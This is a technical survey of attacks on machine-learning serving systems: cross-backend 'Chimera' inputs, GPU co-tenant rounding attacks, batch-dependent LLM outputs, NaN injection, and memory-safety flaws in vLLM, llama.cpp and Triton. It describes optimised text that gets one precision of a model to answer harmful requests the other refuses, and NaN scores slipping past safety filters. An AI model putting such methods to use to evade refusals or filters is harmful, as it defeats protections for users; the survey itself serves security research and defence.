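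The regions where backends disagree are small. Möller and colleagues sampled floating-point inputs around each Chimera example and found that almost all the examples were surrounded by other conflicting inputs. These regions extended between 1 and 100,000 ULPs, and rarely more than 100 for pairs of CPU backends. For a bright pixel, even the largest regions are little more than one brightness level wide, so resizing or recompressing the image would probably move it out of the region.

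The attacker in these experiments also knows the model's weights and the backends, and can run the model and compute gradients on each backend. This is realistic for a public model on common hardware, but much less so for a company's private model.

### Noise with a secret key

Möller and colleagues first tried adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist deliberately altered inputs. It cut the attack's success rate by 30–40%, but a longer search reversed part of that reduction. The training moves the boundary between labels but doesn't remove the pockets along it.

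Their defence adds a little noise to each input before passing it to the model. A random-number generator produces the noise from the input and a secret key, so the same input always gets the same noise and the model's answers stay repeatable. Without the key, an attacker cannot predict where the noise will move the image. The noise only needs to be larger than the pockets, which were at most 100,000 ULPs in these tests. Adding the noise had no measurable effect on accuracy.

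Möller and colleagues then tested an adaptive attacker, who searched for images that survived noise generated from the attacker's own key. The success rate fell from 19.2% to zero on FMNIST. On CIFAR it fell from 95.26% to zero between CPU and GPU, and from 18.04% to 0.69% between CPU backends.

The defence doesn't make the backends agree, so an image can still happen to produce different results on them. An attacker who could query two defended machines might submit many candidates and keep any that produce different results. The experiment did not test this attack. Rate limits would slow it down.

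### A neighbour on the same GPU

In *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025) changed the order of the additions instead of the input. Some GPU kernels use atomic additions, in which many threads add their partial results to one total in whatever order they finish. That order depends partly on what else the GPU is doing, so an attacker who runs a program on the same GPU can influence how the victim's sums are rounded.

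The first target was a linear classifier, which multiplies 1,000 input numbers by fixed weights, adds the products and checks whether the total is at least zero. Shanmugavelu and colleagues chose inputs whose exact total is zero. In 1,000 identical fp64 runs on an H100, the computed totals varied by about 0.9 billionths on either side of zero. Simulating the other possible orders of addition widened the range to about 3 billionths.

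The attacking program only multiplied square matrices. An optimisation method chose their size by testing one size, measuring how often the classifier gave the attacker's preferred answer, and using the results to pick the next. With the best size, the classifier gave that answer at least 82.7% of the time.

Shanmugavelu and colleagues then moved the inputs away from the boundary in steps of 10⁻¹². The attack stopped working at 2,400 steps, or 2.4 billionths, because at that distance no order of addition gives the other answer. Without the attack, the answer stopped varying at 700 steps. The attack more than tripled the range of vulnerable inputs, but the range was still tiny.

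Shanmugavelu and colleagues also attacked graph neural networks, which classify items by their links to other items and often use atomic additions by default. They counted an attack as successful if it caused a wrong answer in at least 75% of 1,000 runs. On unaltered inputs, the average number of correct answers fell from 405 to 403 out of 500. The attack did more damage to inputs that already had adversarial changes, where one average fell from 316 to 303. They report a largest drop of 4.6%, although those two averages differ by only 2.6 percentage points. The attack became ineffective when they required wrong answers in at least 85% of runs.

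The attacker is a co-tenant who runs programs on the victim's GPU and need not touch the input, so this is not an input-only attack. The attacker also needs a lot of feedback, since the optimisation used up to 100 rounds of 1,000 runs on a fixed input, and the best matrix size varied erratically between inputs. A real victim is unlikely to classify the same input 100,000 times while the attacker watches. Rehearsing on an identical GPU might help, but Shanmugavelu and colleagues did not test whether the result carries over to another machine.

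Language models are mostly safe from this attack. In the blog post *11th September 2025*, Willison (2025) quotes Thinking Machines as finding that a language model's forward pass usually contains no atomic additions. But other users can still affect the model's arithmetic in a more ordinary way.

### How other people's requests change a language model's answer

According to Thinking Machines, changes in batch size are the main reason nearly all language-model services can answer the same prompt differently, even with greedy decoding, where the model always picks the highest-scoring token. Batch size varies with the load on the service.

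LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) measured the effect with Qwen3-8B. Over 50 trials, the same prompt run in batches of varying size produced three or four different outputs, depending on the attention kernel. Another test batched prompts of different lengths cut from the same long text. Prompts of one length, 2,048 tokens, produced between 10 and 18 different outputs.

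*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that answers to one prompt diverged when only the other requests in the batch changed. The likely cause is a near-tie between token scores, but the experiment did not record the scores at the point where the answers split.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, did examine the scores. They ran four language models with greedy decoding in 12 configurations, covering each combination of two GPU types, two GPU counts (two or four) and three batch sizes. For one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, more than 90% of the answers to a set of mathematics problems diverged in bf16, compared with 2.2% in fp32.

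In one example, the first configuration gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the second, "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64%. Such small margins were common in the reasoning models, and their long answers contain many tokens where a near-tie can occur.

Many of these changes are harmless, since two differently worded solutions can both be correct. But the same model's accuracy on 30 competition problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 configurations, or almost three problems.

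An attacker could try to exploit this by flooding a service with requests to change the batch size while a victim is using it. The victim's answer might well change, but the attacker would not choose where, and the new token would be one that already had almost the same probability as the original. None of these experiments steered a model towards a particular answer this way.

### The price of repeatable answers

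Operators can use batch-invariant kernels to keep the batch from affecting a request's output. *CoRun* (2026) defines a kernel as batch-invariant if a request gets the same output whatever else is in the batch and wherever the request sits in it. These kernels usually use the same tile size and summation order for all batches, which is slower than choosing the best kernel for each shape.

The first versions were slow. LMSYS cites a 61.5% slowdown for Thinking Machines' kernels and reports an average slowdown of 34.35% for its own version with two of its three attention kernels. With this version, every test produced only one distinct output. *LLM-42* describes a batch of 11 requests in which only one needed a repeatable answer. All 11 had to use the slower kernels, and the total output per second fell by 56%.

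Newer methods add much less delay. *BlockLock* (2026) keeps the batch shape fixed and uses the normal kernels, which increased latency by 5.4–6.9% in vLLM, while vLLM's batch-invariant kernels more than doubled it in the same test. Xin, Feng and colleagues observe in *Detent* (2026) that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, so the software only has to hold constant the few batch-dependent values that decide which kernel runs. On two models spread over several GPUs, their method took 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per output token. The serving programs' own deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long.

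The overhead is low enough that many operators could stop one user's traffic from changing another's answer. But batch invariance alone does not make an A100 and an H100 give the same answer. That requires kernels that add in the same order on both, like the ones Cooper and colleagues wrote, or enough precision to make near-ties rare. Yuan and colleagues propose storing the weights in bf16 and converting them to fp32 just before each multiplication. This kept divergence below 3.4% and used 34% less memory than running entirely in fp32.

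### Has anyone built a text Chimera?

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models*, came closest. They searched for text that makes a model behave one way in bf16 and another way in fp16. As in the search for Chimera images, the method gave each version of the model a different target and optimised for both at once. For an average of 84% of harmful requests across four open models, the search found text that one version refused and the other did not. Random search on one of the models succeeded for only 2%, so such text is unlikely to turn up without a deliberate search.

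This result depends on the two copies of the model using different number formats. When Wang and colleagues loaded both copies in the same format, the outputs were identical to the last bit. Moving from fp16 to bf16 makes the rounding steps eight times coarser. Two GPUs that use the same format differ mainly in how they carry out their sums, and this difference is usually much smaller and so harder to exploit.

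Zhang and colleagues also tried to extend their method from images to text. They got different responses from versions of a model that used different number formats, but only after many attempts. The search was unstable because text can only change by whole tokens. It also needed a lot of GPU memory, and they judged the method unsuitable for language models.

There seems to be no published case of text optimised to make two machines give different answers when running the same model in the same format. But an attacker might not need optimisation. Wimbauer and colleagues started with about 7,000 prompts, including 5,000 ordinary yes/no questions from a public benchmark, and kept those whose answers differed usefully between systems. The World Cup question is one of these ordinary prompts. Selecting prompts already works on text, though it gives the attacker less choice of subject than optimisation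 would.

### Why not use an ordinary adversarial example?

An attacker who can bring an input to the boundary between two answers can usually push it across. The result is an ordinary adversarial example, an input with small deliberate changes that make the model answer wrongly, and it normally works on every machine. Möller and colleagues' search begins with 2,000 steps of a conventional attack on a single backend. When they tested a standard method for making adversarial examples, almost none of its images were Chimeras, which get different labels from two backends. The rate was 1.76% between CPU and GPU on CIFAR, and zero between CPU backends.

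This objection is probably decisive for an attacker who only wants a wrong answer. A Chimera example takes more work, requires more knowledge of the victim's system and stops working if someone resizes the image. Machine dependence helps only an attacker who needs the model to answer correctly on another machine.

An input could exploit rounding differences if a company tests a model on one kind of machine and deploys it on another. The attacker's input would give the right answer in testing and fail only in production. An engineer who later runs the same input on a development machine may find nothing wrong. Some customers may also want to check a provider's work by recomputing its answers on their own hardware. An input that produces different answers on the two machines could make an honest provider look dishonest.

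Even without an attacker, a safety test result for one system can be a poor guide to another. In *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026), changing only the serving software altered one model's vulnerability to adversarial prompts by 8.9 percentage points. On L40 GPUs, results differed by up to 17.2 points depending on the software. Differences this large may involve more than rounding.

### Finding out what machine the victim uses

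An attacker who wants to target a particular machine first has to know what it is, and rounding differences can reveal this too. Zhang and colleagues developed their method partly so customers could check whether a provider really uses the GPUs it advertises, but an attacker could use it the same way.

For language models, a classifier used the bits of the scores that a service returns with each token to distinguish 18 combinations of GPU, number format and attention kernel. With 256 requests, it was right 83.9% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing. It identified every bf16 combination correctly and made all its mistakes among the fp16 ones. In a more realistic test with SGLang on rented cloud GPUs, accuracy was 99.1% across 16 combinations.

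The attacker also needs to know the model. When Zhang and colleagues trained the classifier on some models and tested it on others, its accuracy in distinguishing four number formats ranged from 22.7% to 60.3%, compared with 25% for guessing.

Many services return only text, but Wimbauer and colleagues showed that text can be enough to identify the software and GPU that produced it. They built 30 systems from four serving programs, six attention kernels and three types of GPU. With greedy decoding, their method identified all three components every time, using as few as 113 prompts. Random sampling made it less reliable. At a temperature of 0.9, it identified the serving program 76% of the time and the GPU 58% of the time, compared with 25% and 33% for guessing.

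This method also needs a reference copy of each candidate system. An attacker can build one for an open model with open-source serving software, but not for the proprietary systems of companies like OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A large service may spread requests over several kinds of chip, and even an attacker who had identified them all could not normally choose which kind processed the input.

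## Can an input cause numerical overflow or NaN?

A rounding difference changes a model's answer only if two answers are nearly tied, but infinity or NaN can ruin the output even when one answer would otherwise be far more probable than the rest. An attacker would also only need to cause the failure on one machine, rather than make two machines produce different results.

Until mid-2026, vLLM users could deliberately cause such a failure through a setting sent with the prompt. Causing one through the prompt's wording is harder, because the model's weights and the number format largely determine how big the numbers get.

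### How a transformer produces infinity or NaN

In fp16, any result well above 65,504 becomes infinity. A model trained in bf16, which has a wider range, may produce larger values without trouble, but those values overflow if someone later runs the model in fp16.

Attention can reach the limit with fairly small numbers. To decide how much one token should draw on another, the model multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds the products. If each list has 128 entries and every entry is 22, the sum is 61,952, which fits in fp16, but raising every entry to 23 makes it 67,712, which is too large. The model then divides the sum by the square root of 128, giving about 5,985, but the sum has already overflowed if the software stored it in fp16 before dividing.

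The next step is softmax, which turns scores into weights that add up to 1. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total:

softmax(xᵢ) = e^(xᵢ) / (e^(x₁) + e^(x₂) + … + e^(xₙ)).

The exponential of a score of 12 overflows fp16. Software avoids this by first subtracting the highest score from every score. This divides the top and bottom of the fraction by the same number, so the exact answer stays the same. The table shows both methods in fp16 for scores of 12, 11 and 10.

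| Score | Exponential | Weight | Score minus maximum | Exponential | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | infinity | NaN | 0 | 1 | 0.665 |
| 11 | 59,872 | 0 | −1 | 0.368 | 0.245 |
| 10 | 22,032 | 0 | −2 | 0.135 | 0.090 |

Without the subtraction, the total is infinite, so the top score becomes infinity divided by infinity, which is NaN, and the others become zero. In fp32, this happens at scores above about 88.7.

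Subtracting the maximum doesn't help if the maximum is infinite, because infinity minus infinity is NaN. This can happen after an earlier overflow, or when every score is minus infinity. Software uses minus infinity to hide tokens that the model should ignore, such as later tokens in the text and the padding that brings short texts up to a common length. The GitHub discussion *Nothing to attend to after combining the causal mask* describes a short text with padding in front. The padding token can't attend to later tokens or to itself, so its scores are all minus infinity and its weights are all NaN. The trigger is the text's length relative to others in the batch.

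Normalisation, which keeps the values in each layer at a similar scale, can also overflow or produce NaN. A common version divides each entry of a token's list by the square root of the average squared entry. In fp16, the square of 256 overflows to infinity, which makes the average infinite too. Dividing by its square root turns every finite entry into zero, so the token's information is lost without any NaN. If all the entries are zero, the division is 0/0, which gives NaN. Developers add a small constant to the average to prevent this, but a constant like 0.00000001 rounds to zero in fp16.

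Very small values can also lead to NaN in fp8. Modular fixed a bug in its software that mishandled groups of near-zero numbers during conversion to fp8 on NVIDIA GPUs. The bug wrote NaN into the model's intermediate values and into the KV cache, the memory where serving software stores the "keys" and "values" computed for earlier tokens so it can reuse them.

Normalisation also limits how large a prompt can make the values inside a model. After the division, no entry in a list of d numbers can exceed the square root of d, whatever the input. With 4,096 entries the limit is 64, before the model multiplies by weights fixed in training. The running total that passes between layers can still grow, since each layer adds to it. But for a given model and maximum prompt length, there is a largest value that any prompt can produce. If that value is safely below the format's maximum at every step,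 no prompt can cause an overflow. Tests on ordinary prompts can't establish this, because a rare combination of tokens might produce much larger values.

### How one NaN spreads

If one entry in a token's list of numbers becomes NaN, the next normalisation step makes every entry NaN, because it averages over the whole list. In the following attention step, each later token's score against this one is NaN, and so is the softmax total that includes that score. All the later tokens then become NaN too, including the last one, which the model uses to predict the next word.

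Tokens before a NaN should be safe because the model isn't supposed to look ahead. This can fail if the software hides later tokens by giving them a weight of zero, since zero times NaN is still NaN. A PyTorch user reported in *nn.MultiheadAttention throwing NaNs for entire batch* that a few NaNs in the input made the library's entire attention output NaN, while the user's own version of attention produced NaNs only at the positions that were NaN in the input.

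By the last layer, the scores for every token in the vocabulary may be NaN. Software that looks for the highest score then typically returns token 0, the first in the list, either because no comparison succeeds or because it treats NaN as the largest value. In many vocabularies that token is an exclamation mark. *FP8, KV Cache Quantization, and the "!!!!" Bug* (viplismism, 2026) investigates a multimodal model running in vLLM that produced only exclamation marks, probably for this reason. The bug involved the conversion of the KV cache to fp8.

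Output that repeats token 0 can also have other causes. *Fix Mamba state corruption from referencing stale block table entries* (minosfuture, 2026) describes a model in vLLM that returned only token 0 because the software was still using a reference to memory from a finished request. The fix clears such references when a request ends.

### Why GPUs make this hard to notice

When a calculation overflows on a CPU, the processor can record the event in a status register, and a program can configure it to stop at that point. NVIDIA GPUs have neither feature. A participant in *NaN results*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, explains that the CUDA maths library instead returns a default result specified in its documentation. *Design and Evaluation of GPU-FPX* (Li, Laguna and colleagues, 2023) says that AMD's GPUs can stop on an exception.

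A NaN in the final output shows that something went wrong, but a program can also lose the NaN along the way and return an ordinary number. *FlowFPX* (Allred, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives a short example, in which a program looks for the largest number in the list 1, 5, NaN, 4. It keeps a running maximum, which it replaces with the next value unless that value is less than or equal to the current maximum. That comparison is always false when either value is NaN, so NaN replaces 5, and then 4 replaces NaN. The program returns 4 instead of 5, with no sign that a NaN occurred.

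Built-in functions can have a similar effect. CUDA's minimum and maximum functions return the other input when one of their two inputs is NaN, according to the Exascale Computing Project's *Tools and Techniques for Floating Point Analysis* (2017). This follows the 2008 version of IEEE 754. Li and colleagues note that the latest version of the standard requires these functions to return NaN instead.

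A lost NaN can also make a program take the wrong branch. Allred and colleagues inserted NaNs into a library for solving differential equations. The library detected the problem and printed a message that it would exit, but then went into an infinite loop. The outer loop repeated until the inner loop finished its work, but the inner loop ran only if one value was less than another, which is never true when either value is NaN.

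Their tool, FloatTracker, records where each infinity or NaN first appears, which operations pass it on and where it disappears. In a shallow-water simulation, it traced NaNs to a subtraction of two infinities, and traced an infinity to the squaring of a number of about −1.5 × 10^31. FloatTracker works on programs in the Julia language, so it cannot track values inside GPU kernels.

GPU-FPX can detect floating-point exceptions even when a kernel's source code is unavailable. It adds a check after each floating-point instruction in the GPU's machine code, and reports each type of exception only once per location to limit traffic between the GPU and CPU. Li and colleagues ran it on 151 scientific and machine-learning programs, using the data that came with them, and found potentially meaningful exceptions in 26. Twelve of these produced infinity, NaN or a division by zero, and the other 14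 produced only subnormal numbers, which are nonzero values very close to zero. The data wasn't chosen to cause exceptions, so exceptional values seem fairly common in working GPU code.

An input that is safe with one build of a program can fail with another, because compiler settings affect the results. For example, NVIDIA's fast-maths option replaces subnormal fp32 numbers with zero. In a program called myocyte, this removed eight subnormal results and introduced six divisions by zero.

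GPU-FPX is more useful for debugging than for protecting a live service. It made more than a third of the programs at least 10 times slower. The 2023 version also checked only fp32 and fp64, so it missed the 16-bit and 8-bit formats that most language models use.

### Searching for inputs that trigger exceptions

GPU-FPX reports the floating-point exceptions that a given input triggers, but an attacker first has to find such an input. Laguna and Gopalakrishnan (2022), in *Finding Inputs that Trigger Floating-Point Exceptions in GPUs via Bayesian Optimization*, automated this kind of search for functions whose source code is unavailable. Bayesian optimisation suits these functions because it only needs to run them. It tries an input, fits a statistical model to the results so far, and uses the model to choose the next input.

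Their tool, Xscope, looks for infinity by trying to make the function's output as high or as low as possible. Subnormal outputs are harder to find this way because they lie in the middle of the range, next to zero. Xscope therefore flips the sign of part of the function's output, so that the subnormal values become the lowest or highest. It often finds NaN without looking for it directly, because calculations with infinity tend to produce it. Since the tester may not know which inputs a function expects, Xscope divides the whole range of floating-point numbers into intervals and searches each one separately.

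Xscope found inputs that triggered exceptions in about 72% of the 58 fp64 functions tested from CUDA's maths library. The follow-up study, *Finding inputs that trigger floating-point exceptions in heterogeneous computing via Bayesian optimization* (Laguna, Tran and Gopalakrishnan, 2023), corrected some false reports from the first version, such as a negative infinity from the exponential function, which is never negative. The share stayed at 72%, and 15 of the functions returned NaN for some input. In most functions, Xscope found more types of exception than random sampling did with the same number of trials.

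The 72% is not a bug rate, because it includes correct results such as NaN for the logarithm of a negative number. Xscope also found inputs to two Bessel functions (used in physics to describe waves) that gave minus infinity on an Intel CPU and NaN on an NVIDIA GPU. A program that handles one of these results correctly may not handle the other.

These functions take one to three numbers as inputs. With four or more inputs, Xscope's most thorough search would take over 12 hours, and a prompt can contain thousands of tokens. GPU-NBDetect, the later tool from Rathnasuriya and colleagues, also tests individual library functions. Neither tool searches for a prompt that makes a whole language model overflow.

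Such a search would be easier in one respect than the search for Chimera examples, because the size of a model's largest internal value has a useful gradient, while the difference between two backends does not. An attacker with the weights could follow that gradient, although they would still be limited to whole tokens. The search would fail if the model's internal values never come near the limit of its number format, which is likely for a model that runs entirely in bf16.

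Some papers use "overflow" for a different problem. *BenchOverflow* (Feiglin, Hutnik and Lapid, 2026) applies it to prompts that make a model write far too much, such as a request for 1,200 trivia questions in one answer. The paper tests nine kinds of prompt on nine models, with a limit of 5,000 tokens per answer. These prompts can raise costs and slow the service for other users without causing any numerical error.

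### Sending NaN as a setting

A request to a language model usually includes settings, such as the temperature, as well as text. The software divides the token scores by the temperature, so a temperature of NaN makes every score NaN.

OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3405* (2026), a security advisory, describes how vLLM failed to reject a temperature of NaN. vLLM checked whether the temperature was below zero, but NaN passed because any such comparison with NaN is false. Positive infinity also passed the checks, while negative infinity was rejected. The bad value then reached the GPU kernels that choose the next token, where it could crash the process running the model and disrupt the service for all users.

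This attack needs no special access, no knowledge of the weights and no search. It is the clearest case of an attacker deliberately causing a numerical exception through input alone. The advisory rates it as medium severity because it threatens the service's availability but not the secrecy of anyone's data. The advisory reports no attacks on live services.

The fix is a single check that the temperature is a finite number. The flaw affects versions of vLLM before 0.23.1rc0, according to its entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, MITRE's *CVE-2026-54235* (2026). NVIDIA's own serving software also rejects NaN in such settings as of *TensorRT-LLM v1.3.0rc24*.

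### Can one user's NaN reach another user?

A crash affects everyone using the server. A NaN might also spread undetected from one request to another, because requests share batches and GPU memory.

*fix bug when not relevant seq has nan data* (baowendin, March 2025) reports a bug in FlashInfer, a library of attention kernels. One kernel sometimes read KV cache entries from outside the request it was processing. Such entries are normally harmless if their weight is zero. But if an earlier request had overflowed and written NaN into the cache, the result could still be NaN after multiplication by zero and corrupt the new request's output.

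To demonstrate this, baowendin put a NaN in an unrelated part of the cache and ran the library's own test. One sequence came out as NaN, while the others in the batch looked normal. The next day, the developers merged a fix that loads zeros in place of the out-of-range entries. The test shows that a NaN could cross from one request to another, but not that a user could create one, because baowendin inserted it by hand.

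A second case involves a shared scaling factor. To save time, vLLM can record a series of GPU operations for a fixed batch size and replay it, filling unused places with padding. *Zero-init MLA attention output buffers to prevent NaN from CUDA graph padding* (elvircrn, 2026) reports that some attention kernels wrote nothing to the padding, leaving whatever was in memory before. The next step converted the whole batch to fp8 with a scaling factor based on its largest value. If the padding still held an old NaN, the scaling factor became NaN, and so did the real request's values.

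Another developer confirmed the mechanism by filling the memory with NaN and then running one real request with 127 padding places. The scaling factor was NaN in all three configurations tested, and the fix made it normal in each. But elvircrn later moved to withdraw the fix because the NaNs seen in production came from a bug in a different component. So this route is possible in principle, but there is no good evidence that it has ever affected a real user.

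If serving software caches the results for a piece of text and they contain NaN, later requests that begin with the same text may reuse them. This is of limited use to an attacker because, in a model that reads from left to right, the cached results for a shared opening, such as a company's standard instructions, do not depend on what a user adds after it. Without a bug like FlashInfer's, the NaN would reach only users whose requests begin with the attacker's own text.

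An answer that changes with the other requests in the batch does not prove contamination. GCVE's *CVE-2026-7141* describes a disputed vulnerability in vLLM, where a third party argues that the reported differences could be ordinary rounding caused by batching. A NaN is better evidence of a fault, since a small change in the order of addition rarely produces one unless the numbers are already close to overflowing.

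### Likely harm and cheap defences

An attacker whose prompt causes an overflow will usually get only an error or garbage in their own session, which is of little use to them. Crashing a server is more serious, though operators can restart it and block the request. Passing a NaN to another user would require both an overflow and a bug that lets the NaN spread to other requests, and the attacker would still have little control over what the victim sees. An undetected NaN is more worrying in systems that act on a number without human review. For example, a filter that blocks content only if its risk score is above 0.9 will let content through when its score is NaN.

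Operators can prevent much of this with little overhead. They can reject non-finite settings, add up long sums in fp32 and keep large intermediate values in bf16. They can also check each request's final scores for NaN, stop any request that has one and avoid reusing its part of the cache. A filter can allow content only if its score is below the threshold, so that a NaN score is blocked.

The vLLM fix cleared memory without adding measurable time, at 168 microseconds per step with or without it. But it kept a separate block of cleared memory for each layer of the model. With DeepSeek-R1, which has 61 layers, this came to about 15 GiB, and another user's server ran out of memory. Sharing one block between all the layers would have taken about 256 MiB. Software can also clear only the padding after each attention step, which uses no extra memory but takes a little time. To help find such bugs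 before deployment, Modular has a debugging option that fills newly allocated memory with NaN, so that a kernel that reads data it never wrote is much more likely to fail obviously.

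## Can an input reach memory-safety bugs in serving software or GPU drivers?

A memory-safety bug lets a program read or write outside a block of memory it has reserved, or keep using the block after releasing it. These bugs can do more harm than numerical errors. A NaN is a bad value stored in the correct location, and it usually spoils an answer or stops the server. An out-of-bounds read can return whatever lies next to the block, such as another user's conversation or a password. An out-of-bounds write can change data the program relies on, including the addresses of the instructions it will run next, which may let an attacker run their own code on the server.

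Much serving software is written in Python, which checks that a list position exists before reading it and raises an error if it doesn't. The faster parts are in C, C++ or CUDA, where the programmer has to write that check. Requests reached bugs where this check was missing several times in 2025 and 2026, mostly through videos, uploaded embeddings and model files, and very rarely through ordinary text. Bugs in the GPU driver are much harder for a request to reach.

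### What the sender controls

Besides text, some services accept lists of token numbers, embeddings the user computed in advance, or a grammar, which is a formal description of the answer's required format. Embeddings arrive as a tensor, an array of numbers with one or more dimensions.

| Part of the request | What the sender chooses | What limits the sender |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The characters and how many there are | The tokeniser produces only valid token numbers, and the server caps the length |
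| Token numbers | Each number and the length of the list | The server should reject numbers outside the vocabulary |
| Images, audio and video | Every byte of the file, including the dimensions or duration it declares | The decoder's checks |
| Embeddings | The shape, the values and, in some formats, the position of each value | The server's checks on the tensor |
| Output-format grammar | The rules, their number and how deeply they nest | The server turns them into a list of permitted tokens at each step |

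Someone who sends text never writes an index or a shape directly. The tokeniser and the model's embedding table turn almost anything a user types into well-formed data. In the guide to its Dynamo serving software, NVIDIA contrasts text input with uploaded embeddings, which skip both steps. Dynamo checks the embeddings' encoding and size, then passes them to the model's first layer.

### Text alone

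The closest thing to a memory-corrupting prompt is a flaw in llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models on ordinary computers. Its tokeniser checked whether tokens would fit in a block of memory before copying them there. OSV's *CVE-2025-52566* (2025) says this check confused signed integers, which can be negative, with unsigned ones, which cannot. A large enough token count can then look negative and pass as small. According to the US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-52566*, carefully manipulated text could make llama.cpp write past the end of the block.

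The advisory rates the flaw's severity at 8.6 out of 10, but classes it as a local attack that needs some action by the user. The attack would probably also need a very long text. If the tokeniser used a signed 32-bit integer, which can hold values up to 2,147,483,647, the text would have to contain more than two billion tokens, far more than public chatbots accept. The developers fixed the flaw in build b5721.

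Two other text-only flaws, both in vLLM, caused crashes. Corgea's *vLLM Vulnerable to Remote DoS via Special-Token Placeholders* reproduces the advisory for the first. Vision models use special tokens to mark where an image belongs in the prompt. If a user typed the names of these tokens without attaching an image, vLLM treated them as real and looked up the image's dimensions in an empty list. Python raised an error instead of reading invalid memory, but in some deployments the process running the model exited and stayed down until somebody restarted it. An attacker could cause this with a single request and didn't need to log in.

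The second flaw let an invalid index reach the GPU. It involved speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses the next several tokens and the main model checks the guesses and replaces the bad ones. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3542* (2026), a certain sequence of overlapping and cancelled requests made vLLM choose 151,936 as a replacement token. That number was invalid because the vocabulary of the Qwen3 model in the test is numbered from 0 to 151,935. vLLM converted the number to −1 and fed it back to the model as input. A check in the GPU code then failed, which stopped the process and ended every user's requests.

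The requests were well-formed and used ordinary features, including output formats and lists of forbidden words. The combination of settings and timing seems to have mattered more than the wording. Without the check on the GPU, an index of −1 might have made a kernel read the memory just before the embedding table. vLLM's developers fixed the bug in version 0.24.0.

An ordinary text prompt can therefore reach software bugs and occasionally crash a server. But only one of these three bugs corrupts memory, and triggering it probably requires a text far too long for a hosted service to accept.

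### Images and video

A media file includes a description of its contents. For an image, this typically gives the width and height, which the decoder uses to reserve memory for the decompressed pixels. If the file contains more data than those dimensions imply and the decoder doesn't check, it writes past the end of the reserved memory. The attacker chooses the data, which makes this kind of bug much more useful to them than one that always writes the same value.

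To turn such a write into running code, an attacker usually needs to know where things are in memory. Operating systems make this hard by placing a program's memory at random addresses. NVD's *CVE-2026-22778* describes how vLLM weakened this protection. When a user sent an invalid image, the image library produced an error message containing a memory address, and vLLM returned the message to the user. This cut the number of possible locations from 4 billion to about eight.

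The second half of the attack was an overflow in a decoder for JPEG 2000, an image format that can also appear inside videos. vLLM used the decoder through the media libraries OpenCV and FFmpeg. An attacker could run commands on a server hosting a video model by sending the server a link to a malicious video, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026). A default installation of vLLM required no login, and turning on API keys did not rule out the attack. The flaw dates from version 0.8.3, and the developers fixed it in 0.14.1.

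This is the strongest documented case for the input-only attacker, who needs no access beyond the right to submit a video. But it is hardly a GPU attack, because the decoder runs before the model receives any frames and the model's arithmetic plays no part.

NVIDIA has had to fix DALI, its library for preparing images and videos for neural networks, because flaws in it could let malicious code onto a system, heise online's *AI Tools* reports.

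### Three attempts to fix one flaw

Uploaded embeddings give the sender more direct control than any other input. In vLLM, they could trigger a memory-corruption bug that took the developers three rounds to fix.

The flaw involved sparse tensors, which save space by storing only the nonzero numbers and their positions. For example, a million-entry list with two nonzero numbers can be stored as those two numbers, their positions and the list's length. To rebuild the full list, the software reserves memory for it and writes each number at its stated position. If the sender gives a position of two million and the software doesn't check it, the software writes outside the reserved memory.

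PyTorch can check the positions but leaves the check off by default because it takes time. vLLM checked the tensor's number format before expanding it but not the positions. OSV's *GHSA-mrw7-hf4f-83pf* (2025) rates the flaw's severity at 8.8, since an attacker can reliably crash the server and possibly execute code. The bad write occurs in the server's main memory because vLLM loads the tensor there before sending anything to the GPU.

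Any user of the interface could exploit the flaw. The advisory's severity score is for an attacker with a low-privilege account, while Red Hat's *CVE-2025-62164* describes the interface as unauthenticated. The difference probably reflects whether the operator has set up API keys.

The first fix, in version 0.11.1, turned uploaded embeddings off by default. This protected most servers, but those with the feature turned on were still vulnerable, according to OSV's *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026). The developers added the missing position check in version 0.13.0.

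That check relied on a setting shared by the whole process. vLLM turned the setting on, expanded the tensor and restored the previous value. If a user sent several embeddings at once, vLLM could finish one and restore the old value before checking another. The NixOS security tracker entry *vLLM* describes this third flaw, which affected versions from 0.20.2rc0 until the fix in 0.26.0. The flaw could cause a loss of service and has a severity score of only 6.3.

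An embedding with the wrong shape can crash a server even if every position is valid. vLLM used to check how many dimensions an image embedding had but not how long each one was. GCVE's *GHSA-PMQF-X6X8-P7QW* (2025) reports that a tensor with the wrong length could crash the server even if its model didn't support image embeddings. The documentation still warns that embeddings of the wrong shape may crash vLLM, and tells operators to enable uploaded prompt embeddings only for trusted users.

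### Bugs in the server around the model

A server also has to receive requests, track them and free their memory afterwards. NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server (unrelated to the Triton programming language) has had flaws in this part of its code. One is a double free, in which a program frees the same block of memory twice and can corrupt its record of which blocks are available. A remote user could crash the server by cancelling a stream before Triton had processed it, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in NVIDIA Triton Inference Server* (2025). The content of the request seems to be irrelevant.

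AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory* lists two out-of-bounds reads in Triton that could disclose information, both fixed in version 25.07. It also lists a crash that needs a certain model configuration and an input that causes an underflow. This crash would be hard to find by testing inputs on a different model.

More Triton flaws were disclosed in 2026. One let an attacker crash the server without logging in, because the server did not properly validate request data (Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA Triton Inference Server EVBufferToJson Uncaught Exception Denial-of-Service Vulnerability* (2026)). A group of eight, published in May, included an authentication bypass and could, at worst, allow code execution (Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in NVIDIA Triton Inference Server (May 2026)* (2026)). In September, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security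 advisory (AV26-900)* (2026) reported more flaws in versions up to 26.06.

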